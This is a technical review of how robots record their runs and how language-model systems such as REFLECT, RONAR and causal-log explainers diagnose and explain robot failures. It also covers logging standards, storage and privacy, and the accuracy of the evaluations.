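Many failed runs log no errors, so the easiest way to look for the cause, searching the log for errors, often finds nothing. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote and revised programs for simulated robot arms, with tasks that included hanging a tool on a hook and packing syringes into a container. In the failure analysis, 49 per cent of failures were misplaced objects, and 93 per cent of those came from programs that finished without an error.

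The 93 per cent figure partly reflects how the researchers sorted the failures. If a program stopped with a grasping error, they counted it as a grasping failure, even though the object also ended up in the wrong place. The share of all failures is a better guide. They identified 47 per cent only because a finished program had not met its goal, and 36 per cent from an error message. A log of errors alone would have missed about half the failures. The simulator provided every object's position, whereas a real robot needs a camera or another sensor to check the result.

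Better programs may make this problem more common. After two rounds of revision, perception, grasping and reaching errors made up a smaller share of failures, while the share from misplaced objects rose from 31 to 39 per cent and the share from runs that hit the step limit rose from 8 to 14 per cent. The revised programs got further into the task before failing, and most failures in the two growing categories had no error message.

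The study's own records also had a gap. About 7 per cent of failures came from programs that stopped themselves after a check failed, but the researchers couldn't tell which check had failed because they hadn't stored a trace of the test runs.

Even when the failure is obvious, its cause may lie several steps earlier. In a separate experiment, a model revised its program after receiving feedback on the whole episode, each motion, or each skill, such as locating an object. The table gives the percentage of test objects that the revised programs handled successfully.

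| Feedback | All five tasks | Tool hanging | Syringe packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episode | 25 | 7 | 90 |
| Each motion | 36 | 45 | 55 |
| Each skill | 52 | 90 | 50 |

In the tool task, the robot estimated the position of a ring on a wrench incorrectly and later missed the hook. With feedback on the whole episode, the model kept attributing the failure to the final reach and rewriting that part. Feedback on each motion was more useful but left out perception. Feedback on each skill included the values that the skill returned, including the incorrect position estimate.

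More detail did not help with the syringes, where the final position already made the mistake clear. The experiment measured repair rather than explanation, but both require finding the cause. The results suggest logging what each skill received and returned, even if the explainer later gets only part of that record.

### When both modules report success

A failure can also arise between two modules that each work as designed. In *DeepInsight II*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that had to find and greet a user, work out which object the user wanted to hear about, and present it. The object was a vehicle, so the robot also had to drive to a suitable viewpoint. The driving skill ended as soon as the robot reached the right position, but the greeting skill also needed the robot to face the user. In a separate test of this handoff, 8 of 10 attempts failed before the researchers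 added an orientation check.

One diagnostic system compares the state that each module reports with a state reconstructed from other evidence, such as the robot's position and video. If a module reports success but its result fails the check, the system attributes the failure to the condition for ending that skill. If the result is sound but the next skill's starting conditions aren't met, it attributes the failure to the handoff. If every listed condition holds and the combined step still fails, either a condition is missing from the list or the robot can't position itself accurately enough. The system can also return no diagnosis.

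In 20 simulated episodes, 10 failed, and in 6 of those the modules on both sides of the handoff reported success. The real-robot test had only 8 episodes. The system's verdict on whether the task had succeeded matched the human reviewers' in all 8. Three episodes failed or only partly succeeded, and its verdict on the handoff matched theirs in two of them. Two out of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 per cent. The reviewers also used the robot's trace, along with video and what they saw on site, so their judgements weren't fully independent of the system's evidence.

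One of the real failures shows why a module's status isn't enough. The robot failed between driving and greeting, although both modules had reported success. The system identified an unmet starting condition and cited the interval from 39.3 to 49.1 seconds. Li and colleagues point to drift in the robot's estimate of its position, which they could only narrow to between 0.10 and 0.20 metres. Their simulations had left 0.20 metres of slack, so the drift used up at least half of it. Logging the estimated position more often wouldn't have solved this, because the estimate was wrong. An engineer would need a separate measurement, for example from a camera in the room.

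At each handoff, a log should include the test that ended the first skill, the starting conditions of the second, and the measured values for both. Li and colleagues write all events to a single trace that nobody can edit afterwards, with identifiers that link each event to the one that led to it. They also log emergency stops and human interventions. Without those entries, an explainer could attribute a stop to the robot's planner when a bystander had pressed the emergency stop button.

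### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal status so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened. They also argued that robots without one were unlikely to win public trust.

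The 2022 draft standard turned this idea into a file format. It has fields for commanded and actual motor positions, several kinds of sensor, images, sound, text commands, and each decision with an optional reason. In one example, the robot turns left with the reason "obstacle detected", and two of its eight infrared readings differ from the rest, so an investigator can compare the reason with the data. But the example omits the commanded wheel angles, so an investigator can't check whether the wheels moved as commanded. Among the operational fields, only the robot's time and a checksum are compulsory, and none is specifically for detections, although manufacturers can define extra fields.

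The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds by default. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel a metre between records, and a cup could slip and fall in that time. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its own recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?" An explainer on a separate computer could avoid the problem by reading a copy of the records.

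The proposal has advanced slowly. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) describes early work on a software version, and the University of Oxford's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots* reports a presentation to a UK parliamentary group. The 2022 document is labelled draft 0.1 and invites comments, and no finished standard appears to have followed.

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, has progressed further. It was published in March 2022, is listed as active and is available free of charge (IEEE, 2022). It defines measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, and applies to chatbots as well as care robots (OECD, *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*). The draft distinguished five groups with an interest in transparency, including users and bystanders (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021, *IEEE P7001*). According to IEEE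 SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, recorders in driverless cars had shown investigators what went wrong but not why.

A newer standard, CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), classifies the information that people may need about an AI system. It covers AI in general, so a robot's developers still have to decide which topics to record and how often.

### Storage, bandwidth and privacy

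A log's total size is the sum, over all streams, of record size times the number of records. The estimate below is for a small delivery robot working an eight-hour day, and it assumes typical recording rates.

| Stream | Assumed rate | Per hour | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor commands and measurements | 100 a second, 400 bytes each | 144 MB | 1.2 GB |
| Laser scans | 10 a second, 2,880 bytes each | 104 MB | 0.8 GB |
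| Behaviour-tree results | 500 a second, 20 bytes each | 36 MB | 0.3 GB |
| Detector results, including empty ones | 10 a second, 500 bytes each | 18 MB | 0.1 GB |
| Log messages | 20 a second, 150 bytes each | 11 MB | 0.1 GB |
| Compressed video | 4 megabits a second | 1,800 MB | 14 GB |
| Uncompressed colour video | 640 × 480 pixels, 30 images a second | 99,500 MB | 796 GB |

Everything except video comes to about 2.5 GB a day, so there is little reason to leave out empty detections or tree results to save space. Video takes up most of the space. Saving one image every ten seconds, as the draft standard suggests, would take about 0.9 GB a day at the 307,200 bytes per image in its example, or twice that if the recorder writes the images in hexadecimal as specified. But images ten seconds apart could easily miss the moment when a person crossed the corridor.

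Bandwidth is a tighter limit than storage. Uncompressed video would take about 221 megabits a second, which could overwhelm a shared wireless network. The other streams together take about 0.7 megabits a second. The robot can store its log on board and upload it while charging.

Recorders usually overwrite their oldest data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) puts the typical capacity at 17 to 25 hours for aircraft and as little as 30 seconds for cars. A 64 GB card would hold about 30 hours of the robot's log with compressed video.

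The robot should always keep the last ten minutes of video, which takes only 300 MB, so that a user's question can trigger a save. Some designs save video only when the robot reports an error, which would lose the evidence for every failure the robot doesn't report. Compression can remove detail that affected the detector, so the robot should also keep the exact image whenever a detection appears or disappears.

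Recording also raises privacy questions, which are harder to settle by calculation. A home robot's cameras and microphones record people who may never have agreed to it, and even a log without images can reveal when they are at home. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) listed privacy among the open research questions for the black box, along with what to record, how often and over what period.

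Storing detections without images is less intrusive but removes evidence. In the coat-stand case, the detector's output would show only a person, and an engineer would need the image to discover the mistake. Blurring faces would often preserve enough of the scene for this. Another compromise is to keep images for less time. If the robot deleted them after a day but kept its other records for a month, an engineer could still confirm that a detection had caused last week's stop, but couldn't check whether anyone had been there.

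## Turning the recording into text a model can use

A robot's log is mostly numbers and images, and even a short run produces more than a language model can process. In the storage estimate above, one laser scan takes 2,880 bytes, enough for 720 distance readings. At ten scans a second, a minute of driving yields 432,000 readings. Models process text in short chunks called tokens, and each reading would probably need about three, so one minute from one sensor would take more than a million tokens.

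A program therefore has to shorten the log and put it into words first. Either step can drop the cause of the failure or add a false one, as described earlier for captioners.

### How REFLECT builds its summary

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) turns data from a depth camera, a microphone and the robot's gripper into three layers of text. It handles kitchen tasks such as boiling water or frying an egg, and later systems use its design as a baseline.

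The first layer is a scene graph for each camera frame, which lists the objects, their states and their relative positions. An object detector labels the image, and the depth readings place the labelled pixels in three dimensions. Fixed rules then determine the spatial relations between objects. For example, a potato is "inside" a bowl if the two are within 5 cm of each other and more than half of the potato's points lie within the bowl's outer shape. To decide whether a fridge is open, the system uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, and picks the best match from a list of permitted states.

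The system labels sounds in a similar way. It cuts the audio into its louder stretches and gives each one the label with the highest similarity score:

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L} C(s, l)$$

Here *s* is the stretch of sound, *L* is the list of labels and *C* is the similarity. The formula always returns a label, even when none fits well. If a motor cut out noisily and the list had no label for that, the text would contain the closest label instead.

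For the second layer, the system keeps a frame only if the scene graph has changed, a sound has started or ended, or the robot has finished a subgoal such as "put pot in sink". A template turns each of these key frames into a caption. The third layer contains only the captions from the end of each subgoal.

GPT-4 processes the shortest layer first. For each subgoal, it gets the final caption and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the robot succeeded. If the answer is "no", it gets the key-frame captions up to that moment and explains what caused the failure. If every answer is "yes" but the task still failed, GPT-4 has to explain what was wrong with the plan, given the premise that the robot carried out every action successfully. If GPT-4 has wrongly approved a subgoal, that premise is false, and it has to find a mistake in a plan that may be sound.

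The summary is also limited by design to objects that the plan mentions and objects with a spatial relation to them, and it assumes that the rest of the room stays still. If someone moved a chair into the robot's way, the chair might never appear in the text. Liu and colleagues add that the method is less effective for failures of low-level control, because the text describes objects and their relations but includes little about how the robot moved.

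### What each layer contributed

To test the system, Liu and colleagues built a dataset called RoboFail. It has 100 simulated failures, which they injected by hand, and 30 real ones, recorded while a person steered a robot arm in a toy kitchen. Groups of three people compared each explanation with the labelled cause and marked it correct or incorrect. Because each explanation got a single verdict, an answer like the one in the coffee errand, which was right about the charger and wrong about the plan, might have been marked correct.

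The table gives the percentage of correct explanations for execution failures, in which something went wrong while the robot was carrying out its plan.

| What GPT-4 received | Simulation | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| All of REFLECT | 88.4 | 68.8 |
| REFLECT without sound | not tested | 50.0 |
| Only the captions from the end of each subgoal | 76.7 | 56.3 |
| REFLECT's summary without the subgoal check | 46.5 | 43.8 |
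| A summary written by a language model | 55.8 | 37.5 |
| Captions from BLIP2, a general image captioner | not tested | 6.25 |

The percentages imply 43 simulated cases and only 16 real ones. REFLECT therefore explained 11 of the 16 real failures correctly, which is compatible with a true rate of about 41 to 89 per cent. Without sound, it explained 8 correctly. The difference could easily be chance, although a microphone would plausibly help when a robot drops something out of view.

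The gap between 11 correct explanations and BLIP2's one is much harder to attribute to chance. For one frame, BLIP2's caption was "a robot is holding a bowl in a kitchen", which is accurate but contains almost nothing that could explain a failure. REFLECT's caption for the same frame included the open fridge door, the apple in the white bowl and the dark blue bowl in the gripper.

Summaries written by a language model had a similar weakness. In one simulated run, the robot tried to take an egg out of a closed fridge. The summary included the robot's reach for the egg and the empty gripper, but left out the fridge door. Until someone has identified the failure, it is unclear which details a summary needs.

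The fourth row of the table is more surprising. GPT-4 had REFLECT's summary but identified the cause in only 20 of the 43 simulated cases when asked for it directly, compared with 38 when it checked the subgoals first. A model with the evidence in its prompt can still miss the cause if nothing directs it to the relevant part of the run.

The simulator also supplied every object's identity and state, so the 88.4 per cent shows how well the summary and GPT-4 worked without perception errors. Liu and colleagues blame such errors for the lower scores on real recordings. There, REFLECT found the time of the failure in 15 of the 16 cases but explained only 11 correctly, so in at least four it identified the right moment but missed the cause.

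### A caption that doesn't fit

Perfect detection doesn't guarantee a correct and complete description. Liu and colleagues print the full prompt for a run of the "boil water" task in which the robot drops a pot on the way to the stove. At 00:34, the caption puts the pot in the gripper, full of water. At 00:36, the sound label is "something drops", and the caption lists the pot as empty and on a countertop. The captions are either wrong or leave out how the pot was emptied and ended up there. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The run presumably had perfect detection, because the captions also describe the pot as "clean", a state the system tracked only in simulation.

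GPT-4's explanation was that the robot had dropped "the pot filled with water at 00:36". The drop has good support, since the gripper was suddenly empty and there was a noise. But a program comparing the explanation with the caption for 00:36 would find a contradiction about the water. Resolving it would require the original frame, so each caption should reference the image and detector output behind it.

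Two layers can also describe the same step differently. When the robot turned on the tap, the subgoal-check caption located the pot inside the sink, while the key-frame caption located it only to the right of a soap bottle. An explainer given only the second caption would have to infer where the water went.

### Newer models on RoboFail

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, skipped the text summary and gave vision-language models the camera frames directly, along with the task and the robot's actions. Their program started at the moment of failure and worked outwards in both directions, keeping a frame only if it looked different enough from the last one kept. Another model, o4-mini, then judged whether each explanation matched the label.

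Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 76 per cent correct in simulation and 57 per cent on the real recordings. REFLECT's 2023 results, combining execution and planning failures, work out at 86 and 73 per cent. The gap doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is worse at diagnosis than GPT-4, the model REFLECT used, because the test conditions differed. REFLECT had audio and, in simulation, perfect detection, and human judges scored its answers. Gupta and colleagues' method was given the time of the failure, which REFLECT had to find for itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer recent, so its score is weak evidence of what current models could do.

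The choice of frames mattered more than their number. Gemini was correct in 66 per cent of simulated cases and 42 per cent of real ones with one frame a second, and did about as well with one frame every four seconds (69 and 43 per cent). Choosing frames that differed raised the scores, although on the real recordings by only about four cases out of 30.

Comparing an explanation's wording with the right answer is also a poor way to score it, because two sentences about a dropped pot can share most of their words but name different causes. On the study's real recordings, explanations from Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a smaller model, had an average similarity of 0.69 to the labels, compared with 0.63 for Gemini's, but the judge accepted only 13 per cent of them, compared with 57 per cent of Gemini's.

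Specialised training didn't solve the problem either. *RoboFAC* (2025) introduced a dataset of about 78,000 questions and answers on robot videos, most of them from simulation. The project's RoboFAC-7B model scored 13 per cent on RoboFail's real recordings, and another specialised model, AHA-13B, scored 47 per cent. Gemini scored 55 per cent with the same judging prompt. Gupta and colleagues report that the specialised models hallucinated explanations in unfamiliar settings, but don't say how often.

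Other recent work uses RoboFail for easier questions. *ThinkAct* (2025) turned the dataset's written explanations into 300 multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks from a list can't invent a cause that isn't on it. *Guardian* (2025) measured classification accuracy. *FailBench* (2026) used the 30 real recordings to test whether models notice failures, but every recording shows a failure, so a model that always answered "failure" would get a perfect score. For the same reason, researchers can't use RoboFail to test whether an explainer would invent a fault in a successful run.

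### Retrieving the relevant log lines

A system can also leave the log as it is and pick out the lines that seem relevant to the user's question. *Using Large Language Models for Interpreting Autonomous Robots Behaviors*, an early test of language models on ROS logs, found that GPT-4 did better than the other models but did not give enough detail to answer every kind of "why" or "how" question. *Explaining Autonomy* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta et al., 2024) added retrieval, in which a program converts the question and each log message into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. The program then gives the model the messages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

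Robots repeat themselves, so the closest messages may be near-copies of one another. According to Scheltinga, in *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, such systems can use a rule called maximal marginal relevance, which in its usual form chooses each new message *d* by

$$\arg\max_{d \notin S}\left[\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(d,q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{d' \in S}\mathrm{sim}(d,d')\right]$$

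Here *q* is the question, *S* is the set of messages already chosen, and λ sets how much weight goes to relevance rather than variety.

A message can resemble the question without having anything to do with the cause. If a user asks "Why didn't you bring my coffee?", the closest messages will probably be the request and the plan. A message about the charger mentions neither coffee nor the kitchen, so it could easily be left out. The model would then be given the plan and the failure but not the reason, and would probably supply a common one. Removing repeated messages can also remove evidence, since forty copies of "retrying" show that the robot was stuck.

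Developers can test for this separately by taking a set of failures with known causes and counting how often the message that reveals the cause reaches the prompt. If it usually doesn't, a better language model won't help much. A simple safeguard would be to add every warning and status change from the last minute of the run to the prompt, even those that barely resemble the question.

Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues evaluated their system on a navigation test from the European Robotics League competition and had technical users rate the quality of its explanations in a questionnaire. These users may catch some errors, but their ratings don't establish how many explanations were true.

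The software is available as a package, described in the Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry *explainable_ros*. The package reads the ROS topic that collects text log messages, so a laser scan or joint position reaches the model only if some program has already described it in words. An optional component captions the camera image every five seconds and writes the caption to the same topic.

Mixing captions with the robot's own messages makes the model more likely to blame a person whom only the captioner reported, the mistake described earlier. ROS log messages include the name of the program that wrote them, so the retrieval step should pass that name to the model, and the prompt should state which programs can influence the robot's behaviour.

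### Narrating the robot's internal state

Cameras and text messages often miss what is happening to the robot's body. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang et al., 2024) describes a home robot whose extended arm caught on a chair outside the camera's view. Most people who watched the recording thought the robot couldn't find the sink. The paper's system, RONAR, had the joint readings, and its narration mentioned that the arm was slightly extended while the robot turned quickly to the right.

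RONAR lines up all the sensor data at 0.2-second intervals. It adds up movement in the camera image and in the joints, and marks a moment as key if the total passes a threshold or the robot moves to a new step of its task. For each key moment, GPT-4o receives separate summaries of nearby objects, the robot's joints and base, and the plan so far, including how earlier steps turned out. It then writes a narration at one of three levels of detail.

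Frame selection often misses the moment of failure. At the setting that Wang and colleagues used, RONAR reduced an average run from 1,018 frames to 30, but kept a frame within 1.5 seconds of the failure in only 62 per cent of cases. Keeping 251 frames raised this to 74 per cent. Selecting frames only at changes of step achieved 57 per cent with 12 frames, so step changes account for most of the benefit. A missed frame doesn't always make an explanation impossible, because later frames may show the consequences. But the test of explanations supplied the moment of failure, so its scores probably don't reflect these misses.

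Putting the numbers into words can also introduce errors. In one published summary, the robot's camera is at 76 per cent of its maximum turn to the left, but the plain-language version of that reading is "My camera is facing mostly straight ahead". At least one must be wrong, and an explainer that relied on it could give a false reason why the robot missed an object. In another example, RONAR narrates that the robot detected no other objects nearby, "ensuring a clear path". But RONAR discards objects beyond a set distance, so the lack of detections doesn't ensure that the path is clear. These are only two examples, and the paper doesn't report how often such errors occur.

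Wang and colleagues had experts check whether the explanations were true by comparing them with labelled causes from a dataset of 70 runs with a real robot. RONAR was about 11 per cent more accurate than REFLECT, though REFLECT worked without sound because the robot had no microphone. RONAR was also more accurate than GPT-4o working from the raw data, by 11 per cent when GPT-4o was used as a language model and by 29 per cent when it was used as a vision-language model. It was 19 per cent more accurate than a version of itself that used only vision.

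In a separate study, 24 people rated narrations from five methods on a scale from 1 to 5. RONAR came first again, with an overall score of 4.50. The vision-language model with raw data scored 3.75 and REFLECT scored 2.81, although REFLECT had explained failures more accurately. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different outputs and the ratings covered only three moments per method. Still, it suggests that a developer who used user ratings to choose between REFLECT and the vision-language model would pick the less accurate one.

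The study also tested whether people could work out what had gone wrong, which is a more useful measure than ratings. Participants diagnosed four failures, each with a different display, and three experts marked their answers. Participants were most accurate with RONAR's narrations. Adding plots of all the raw sensor readings to the video did not make them more accurate than the video alone.

### Choosing which modules to consult

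Many robots already have modules that track the task, the robot's skills and its beliefs about the world in terms that are easy to put into words. In *Grounding Embodied Question-Answering with State Summaries from Existing Robot Modules*, Bustamante, Knauer and colleagues point out that vision-language models miss this information because they answer from camera images. Their framework, *RACCOON*, selects the context relevant to a question, retrieves the matching information from the robot's state and adds it to the prompt.

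A module's report that the gripper holds a cup needs less interpretation than a picture of the gripper. It is also closer to what the robot acted on, even when the module is wrong, as in the coat-stand case.

Selection is again the weak point. A question about coffee might lead the system to select the planner and the map but not the battery. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* found that accuracy dropped without module information, which is a good reason to include it but doesn't show how often a system picks the right modules. One could test this by comparing answers based on the selected summaries with answers based on all of them, and scoring both against known causes. Love and colleagues go further and choose a specialised explainer for each question.

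### Fine-tuning on questions about logs

A developer can also train the model on examples of logs and correct explanations. Scheltinga recorded 75 runs of a simulated TIAGo robot driving between waypoints, 15 in each of five scenarios. The scenarios varied in whether the robot's map included the obstacles and whether the robot could reach every waypoint. GPT-4o wrote 900 answers to questions about the logs, and Scheltinga checked them by hand for errors and hallucinations. She used 80 per cent of the data to train Mistral 7B, a small open model, by adding a small set of weights and training only those.

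Scheltinga argues that fine-tuning reduces the dependence on prompt size and retrieval. The examples no longer have to fit in the prompt, but the log of a new failure still has to be shortened to fit, because the training data can't contain a failure that hasn't happened yet. The study's scenarios involve obstacles and out-of-bounds waypoints, so a model trained on them might learn to blame an obstacle when the robot is actually on its charger. The study didn't test other kinds of failure.

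It also doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the explanations more accurate, because it didn't compare the trained model with the original Mistral 7B. It compared the trained model's answers with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten for experts or non-experts at different lengths. Three language models rated accuracy against the log on a scale from 1 to 7. The original answers averaged 6.51, and the medium-length versions for experts averaged 6.75. One of the judges was GPT-4o, which had written both the training answers and the rewrites.

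Seventeen roboticists then saw log messages from five scenarios and rated both versions of each answer. Their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly in any scenario, but they rated the rewritten answer as significantly more reliable in two (p = 0.013 and p = 0.005). The study was small enough that it could have missed a real difference in accuracy. Still, a developer who rewrites explanations for clarity should check that the new versions aren't more convincing without being more accurate.

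## Limiting what the language model may say

A language model with the right records in its prompt can still add a cause that none of them supports. Developers can prevent some of these additions by leaving the model fewer decisions to make. The table lists four designs, from most to least restrictive.

| Design | What picks the facts | What picks the words | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | A rule for each known failure | The developer, in advance | No answer for failures nobody foresaw |
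| A causal or logical model, reworded | A search through recorded causes | The language model | Rewording can change a fact |
| One explainer per module | A method suited to that module | Depends on the module | The robot may consult the wrong module |
| Free generation with citations | The language model | The language model | A cited record may not support the claim |

### Fixed templates

A template is a sentence with gaps that a program fills from the log. HEXAR's speech explainer uses one to report that the robot ran out of time before it finished an utterance. The explainer can't falsely blame the planner, because its template doesn't mention the planner. A developer can also read every template before the robot is in use.

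The drawback is that limiting what the model may say also limits which questions it can answer. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes earlier systems that answered "Why are you doing this?" by naming a larger task that the current step belonged to, but could not explain why the robot hadn't done something else.

A template can also be false if somebody attaches it to the wrong condition. *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (Galeas, Bensch and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a care-home robot. For the question "Why were you interacting with Pedro?", the system found no matching interaction in the log and returned "The robot has not seen the person", but the robot could have seen Pedro without interacting with him. An error like this is easy to fix permanently, though, because it comes from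 one rule.

LeMasurier and colleagues compared templated explanations with a language model's in *Templated vs. Generative* (2024). According to Love, Andriella and Alenyà, users found the generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy, but this doesn't show which kind was more often true. Zhang and colleagues' participants preferred generated explanations, but the template in that study only listed the tests on a decision path, so the two studies may disagree because one had better templates.

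### Finding the cause before writing the sentence

In a less rigid design, a program works out the cause and a language model puts it into words. The three methods below find causes in different ways and suit different failures.

#### Causal logs

Galeas and colleagues record each event as a row, along with the conditions that led the program to carry it out. Each condition links to the earlier row in which it became true. The robot fills in these rows automatically from its behaviour trees.

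In the paper's example, row 19 records that the robot offered a resident called Alberto the lunch menu. It did so because it had detected him, he had not ordered food, and he had no therapy session outstanding. The link for the therapy condition leads to row 18, which records that the session was no longer outstanding because the robot had started it. Row 17 lists the reasons for starting it: the robot had detected Alberto, he was on the schedule, and it was the right time. The chain ends there because the log has no causes for those three facts. The printed timestamps put the session more than five hours after the change it caused, presumably by mistake, but the links still give the right order.

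These causes are conditions that the robot's program checked, so they are good evidence of why it acted, but they don't explain perception. If the robot mistook a coat stand for Alberto, the chain would end at "person detected" with nothing to suggest a mistake.

The system also has to match the user's question to a row. A classifier, trained on 500 questions about 25 kinds of event, selects the event, and the program takes the most recent match. The classifier selects nothing if its confidence is below 30 per cent or the two best matches are within 10 points of each other. A wrong match would produce a correct explanation of something the user didn't ask about. When a user asks "Why did my father Alberto choose his menu?", the system explains why the robot offered the menu, which is a slightly different question.

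#### Counterfactuals from behaviour trees

Love, Andriella and Alenyà answer questions of the form "Why A and not B?" Their program builds a graph from the behaviour tree. The graph represents whether each node ran, what it returned and, for an action, which option it chose. Designers add the state variables that each node reads or changes and specify how those variables affect one another. The program then changes one recorded value, recalculates everything that depends on it, and checks whether B would have happened.

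The paper's smallest example shows how this works, with labels added here for illustration because its variables have no real-world meaning. A robot first checks that its charger is unplugged, then drives to the kitchen. If either step fails, the robot does something else. On this run the charger is plugged in, so the check fails, and the user asks why the check failed rather than succeeded. Four recorded values could have affected the result, and the program changes each in turn.

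| Change to the recorded run | What the check would have returned |
|---|---|
| The whole tree doesn't run | No result |
| The "check, then drive" branch doesn't run | No result |
| The check doesn't run | No result |
| The charger is unplugged | Success |

Only the last change produces the outcome in the question, so the explanation is that the check failed because the charger was plugged in and would otherwise have succeeded. If the user asks why the robot didn't start driving, the same search finds two causes, the failed check and the charger. When no single change is enough, the program tries pairs, then larger combinations up to a set limit.

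This is a counterfactual test (a rerun with the alleged cause removed), carried out in a model of the robot. Removing any cause it returns changes the outcome in that model, but the model may be incomplete. If a designer forgets that an action changes a variable, the search won't trace a failure through that variable back to the action. The method also assumes that a node always gives the same result for the same inputs.

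To test the method, the researchers changed one starting value in a simulation, found the first difference in the robot's behaviour, and asked the program to explain it. The changed value was among the explanations in all 687 usable comparisons with randomly generated trees and in all 196 with a simulated robot that ran memory exercises. In these tests the causal model was built to match the simulator's rules, which is much harder to do for a real home.

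The program's answer also counted as correct if the changed value was one of several explanations it returned. For the memory exercises, it returned about 10 on average and as many as 37. Somebody still has to choose which of them to tell the user, and if a language model does that, it is again picking the facts.

#### Causal Bayesian networks

Neither method can explain why a cube fell off a stack, because no rule in the robot's program caused the fall. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, learned the causes of such failures from simulation. They used a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph of which variables affect which, with a probability table for each variable. For stacking, the variables were the upper cube's offset in two directions, the height of the drop, the colours of both cubes (presumably included as decoys), and whether the upper cube stayed on.

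The researchers simulated 20,000 attempts with random settings and divided each measurement into intervals. When a real attempt fails, a program starts from its settings and moves one interval at a time until it finds a combination for which

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{settings}) > \varepsilon$$

where ε is a threshold the developer sets. The difference between the two combinations becomes the explanation, for example that the robot released the cube too high and too far to the right. An engineer would still have to find out whether the camera or the arm caused the offset.

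The network's predictions were 70 per cent accurate when the researchers transferred it to real cube stacking, and 72 per cent accurate for dropping spheres into containers. These figures may understate its normal accuracy because, for the cubes at least, the researchers chose test positions where they thought the simulation was most likely to differ from reality. But when the network predicts the wrong outcome, an explanation that relies on it is probably wrong too.

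The search as printed also doesn't check whether the failed settings should have worked. Suppose the robot places a cube well and somebody then knocks the table. The search would probably find that a neighbouring position also has a high chance of success, and the robot would attribute the failure to a harmless offset. Developers could avoid this by checking the original settings first. If the network predicts success for them, the robot should report that the cause lies outside the model.

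### Whether rewording is harmless

Finding the correct cause doesn't help if the language model then changes it. The outputs published by Galeas and colleagues suggest that their approach can lose causal and factual accuracy when the model varies the language, although they state that it maintains both.

An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 reworded a correct explanation, which included the statement that Alberto "had not ordered any food". In one answer for a family member, the model hallucinated a small perceptual event, writing that the robot "saw that he had not eaten yet". A relative could take this to mean that the robot had been watching Alberto's meals, when it had only found no order.

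An answer could also repeat an unsupported detail from a relative's question. When the relative asked why the robot was starting to move around "my father's room", the answer said the robot was in that room, although the text mentioned only "a specified area". The answer also said the robot might remind the father about his medication, which the text didn't mention.

Vague input caused a different problem. One input sentence said that Alberto either had no therapy scheduled that day or had just finished it. One reworded answer said he had no session that day, and another said he had finished one. The text also said that the robot had ended the therapy, so the answer that he had no session was probably false. A separate template for each case would have removed the ambiguity before the text reached the model.

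Thirty participants chose between four model-written versions of each explanation. The criteria included whether the explanation identified causes and effects correctly. Everyone preferred the answer saying that Alberto had not eaten, and 87 per cent preferred the one about the father's room and the medication. Overall, 72 per cent of votes went to versions whose prompts included the user's question and social role. These details made the answers more natural, but the unsupported claim about the room also came from the question.

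In another test, the researchers measured how similar the system's explanations were to ones a team member had written. The human-written explanation for the family member also said that Alberto "did not have lunch yet", so the model would score higher for repeating the error.

#### What a similarity score measures

*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) used similarity to check rewording on a larger scale. An ontology is a formal description of kinds of things and the relations between them, from which a program can derive new facts using logical rules. The researchers recorded 18 runs in which a robot arm and a person inspected 12 computer-drive cases. From the time, cost and number of tasks in each run, the program derived statements such as "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y". It also classified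 a run as typical if each of its values fell in the narrowest range covering at least 68 per cent of runs.

The program wrote out these facts for all 153 pairs of runs at three levels of detail. An open model with 20 billion parameters, gpt-oss:20b, was prompted to make each text shorter and simpler while keeping its meaning. The table gives the averages.

| Detail | Words before | Words after | Readability before | Readability after | Similarity |
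|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 19 | 87 | 86 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 742 | 105 | 68 | 81 | 0.87 |
| High | 1,789 | 132 | 48 | 85 | 0.79 |

The gain in length is large and useful, since few people would listen to a 1,789-word comparison. Readability depends only on the length of words and sentences, and a higher score means easier text. A false sentence can therefore score as well as a true one. The researchers relied on the similarity score to show that the meaning had survived:

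$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of times word *i* appears in the two texts, excluding common words such as "the". Identical counts give 1, and texts that share no words give 0.

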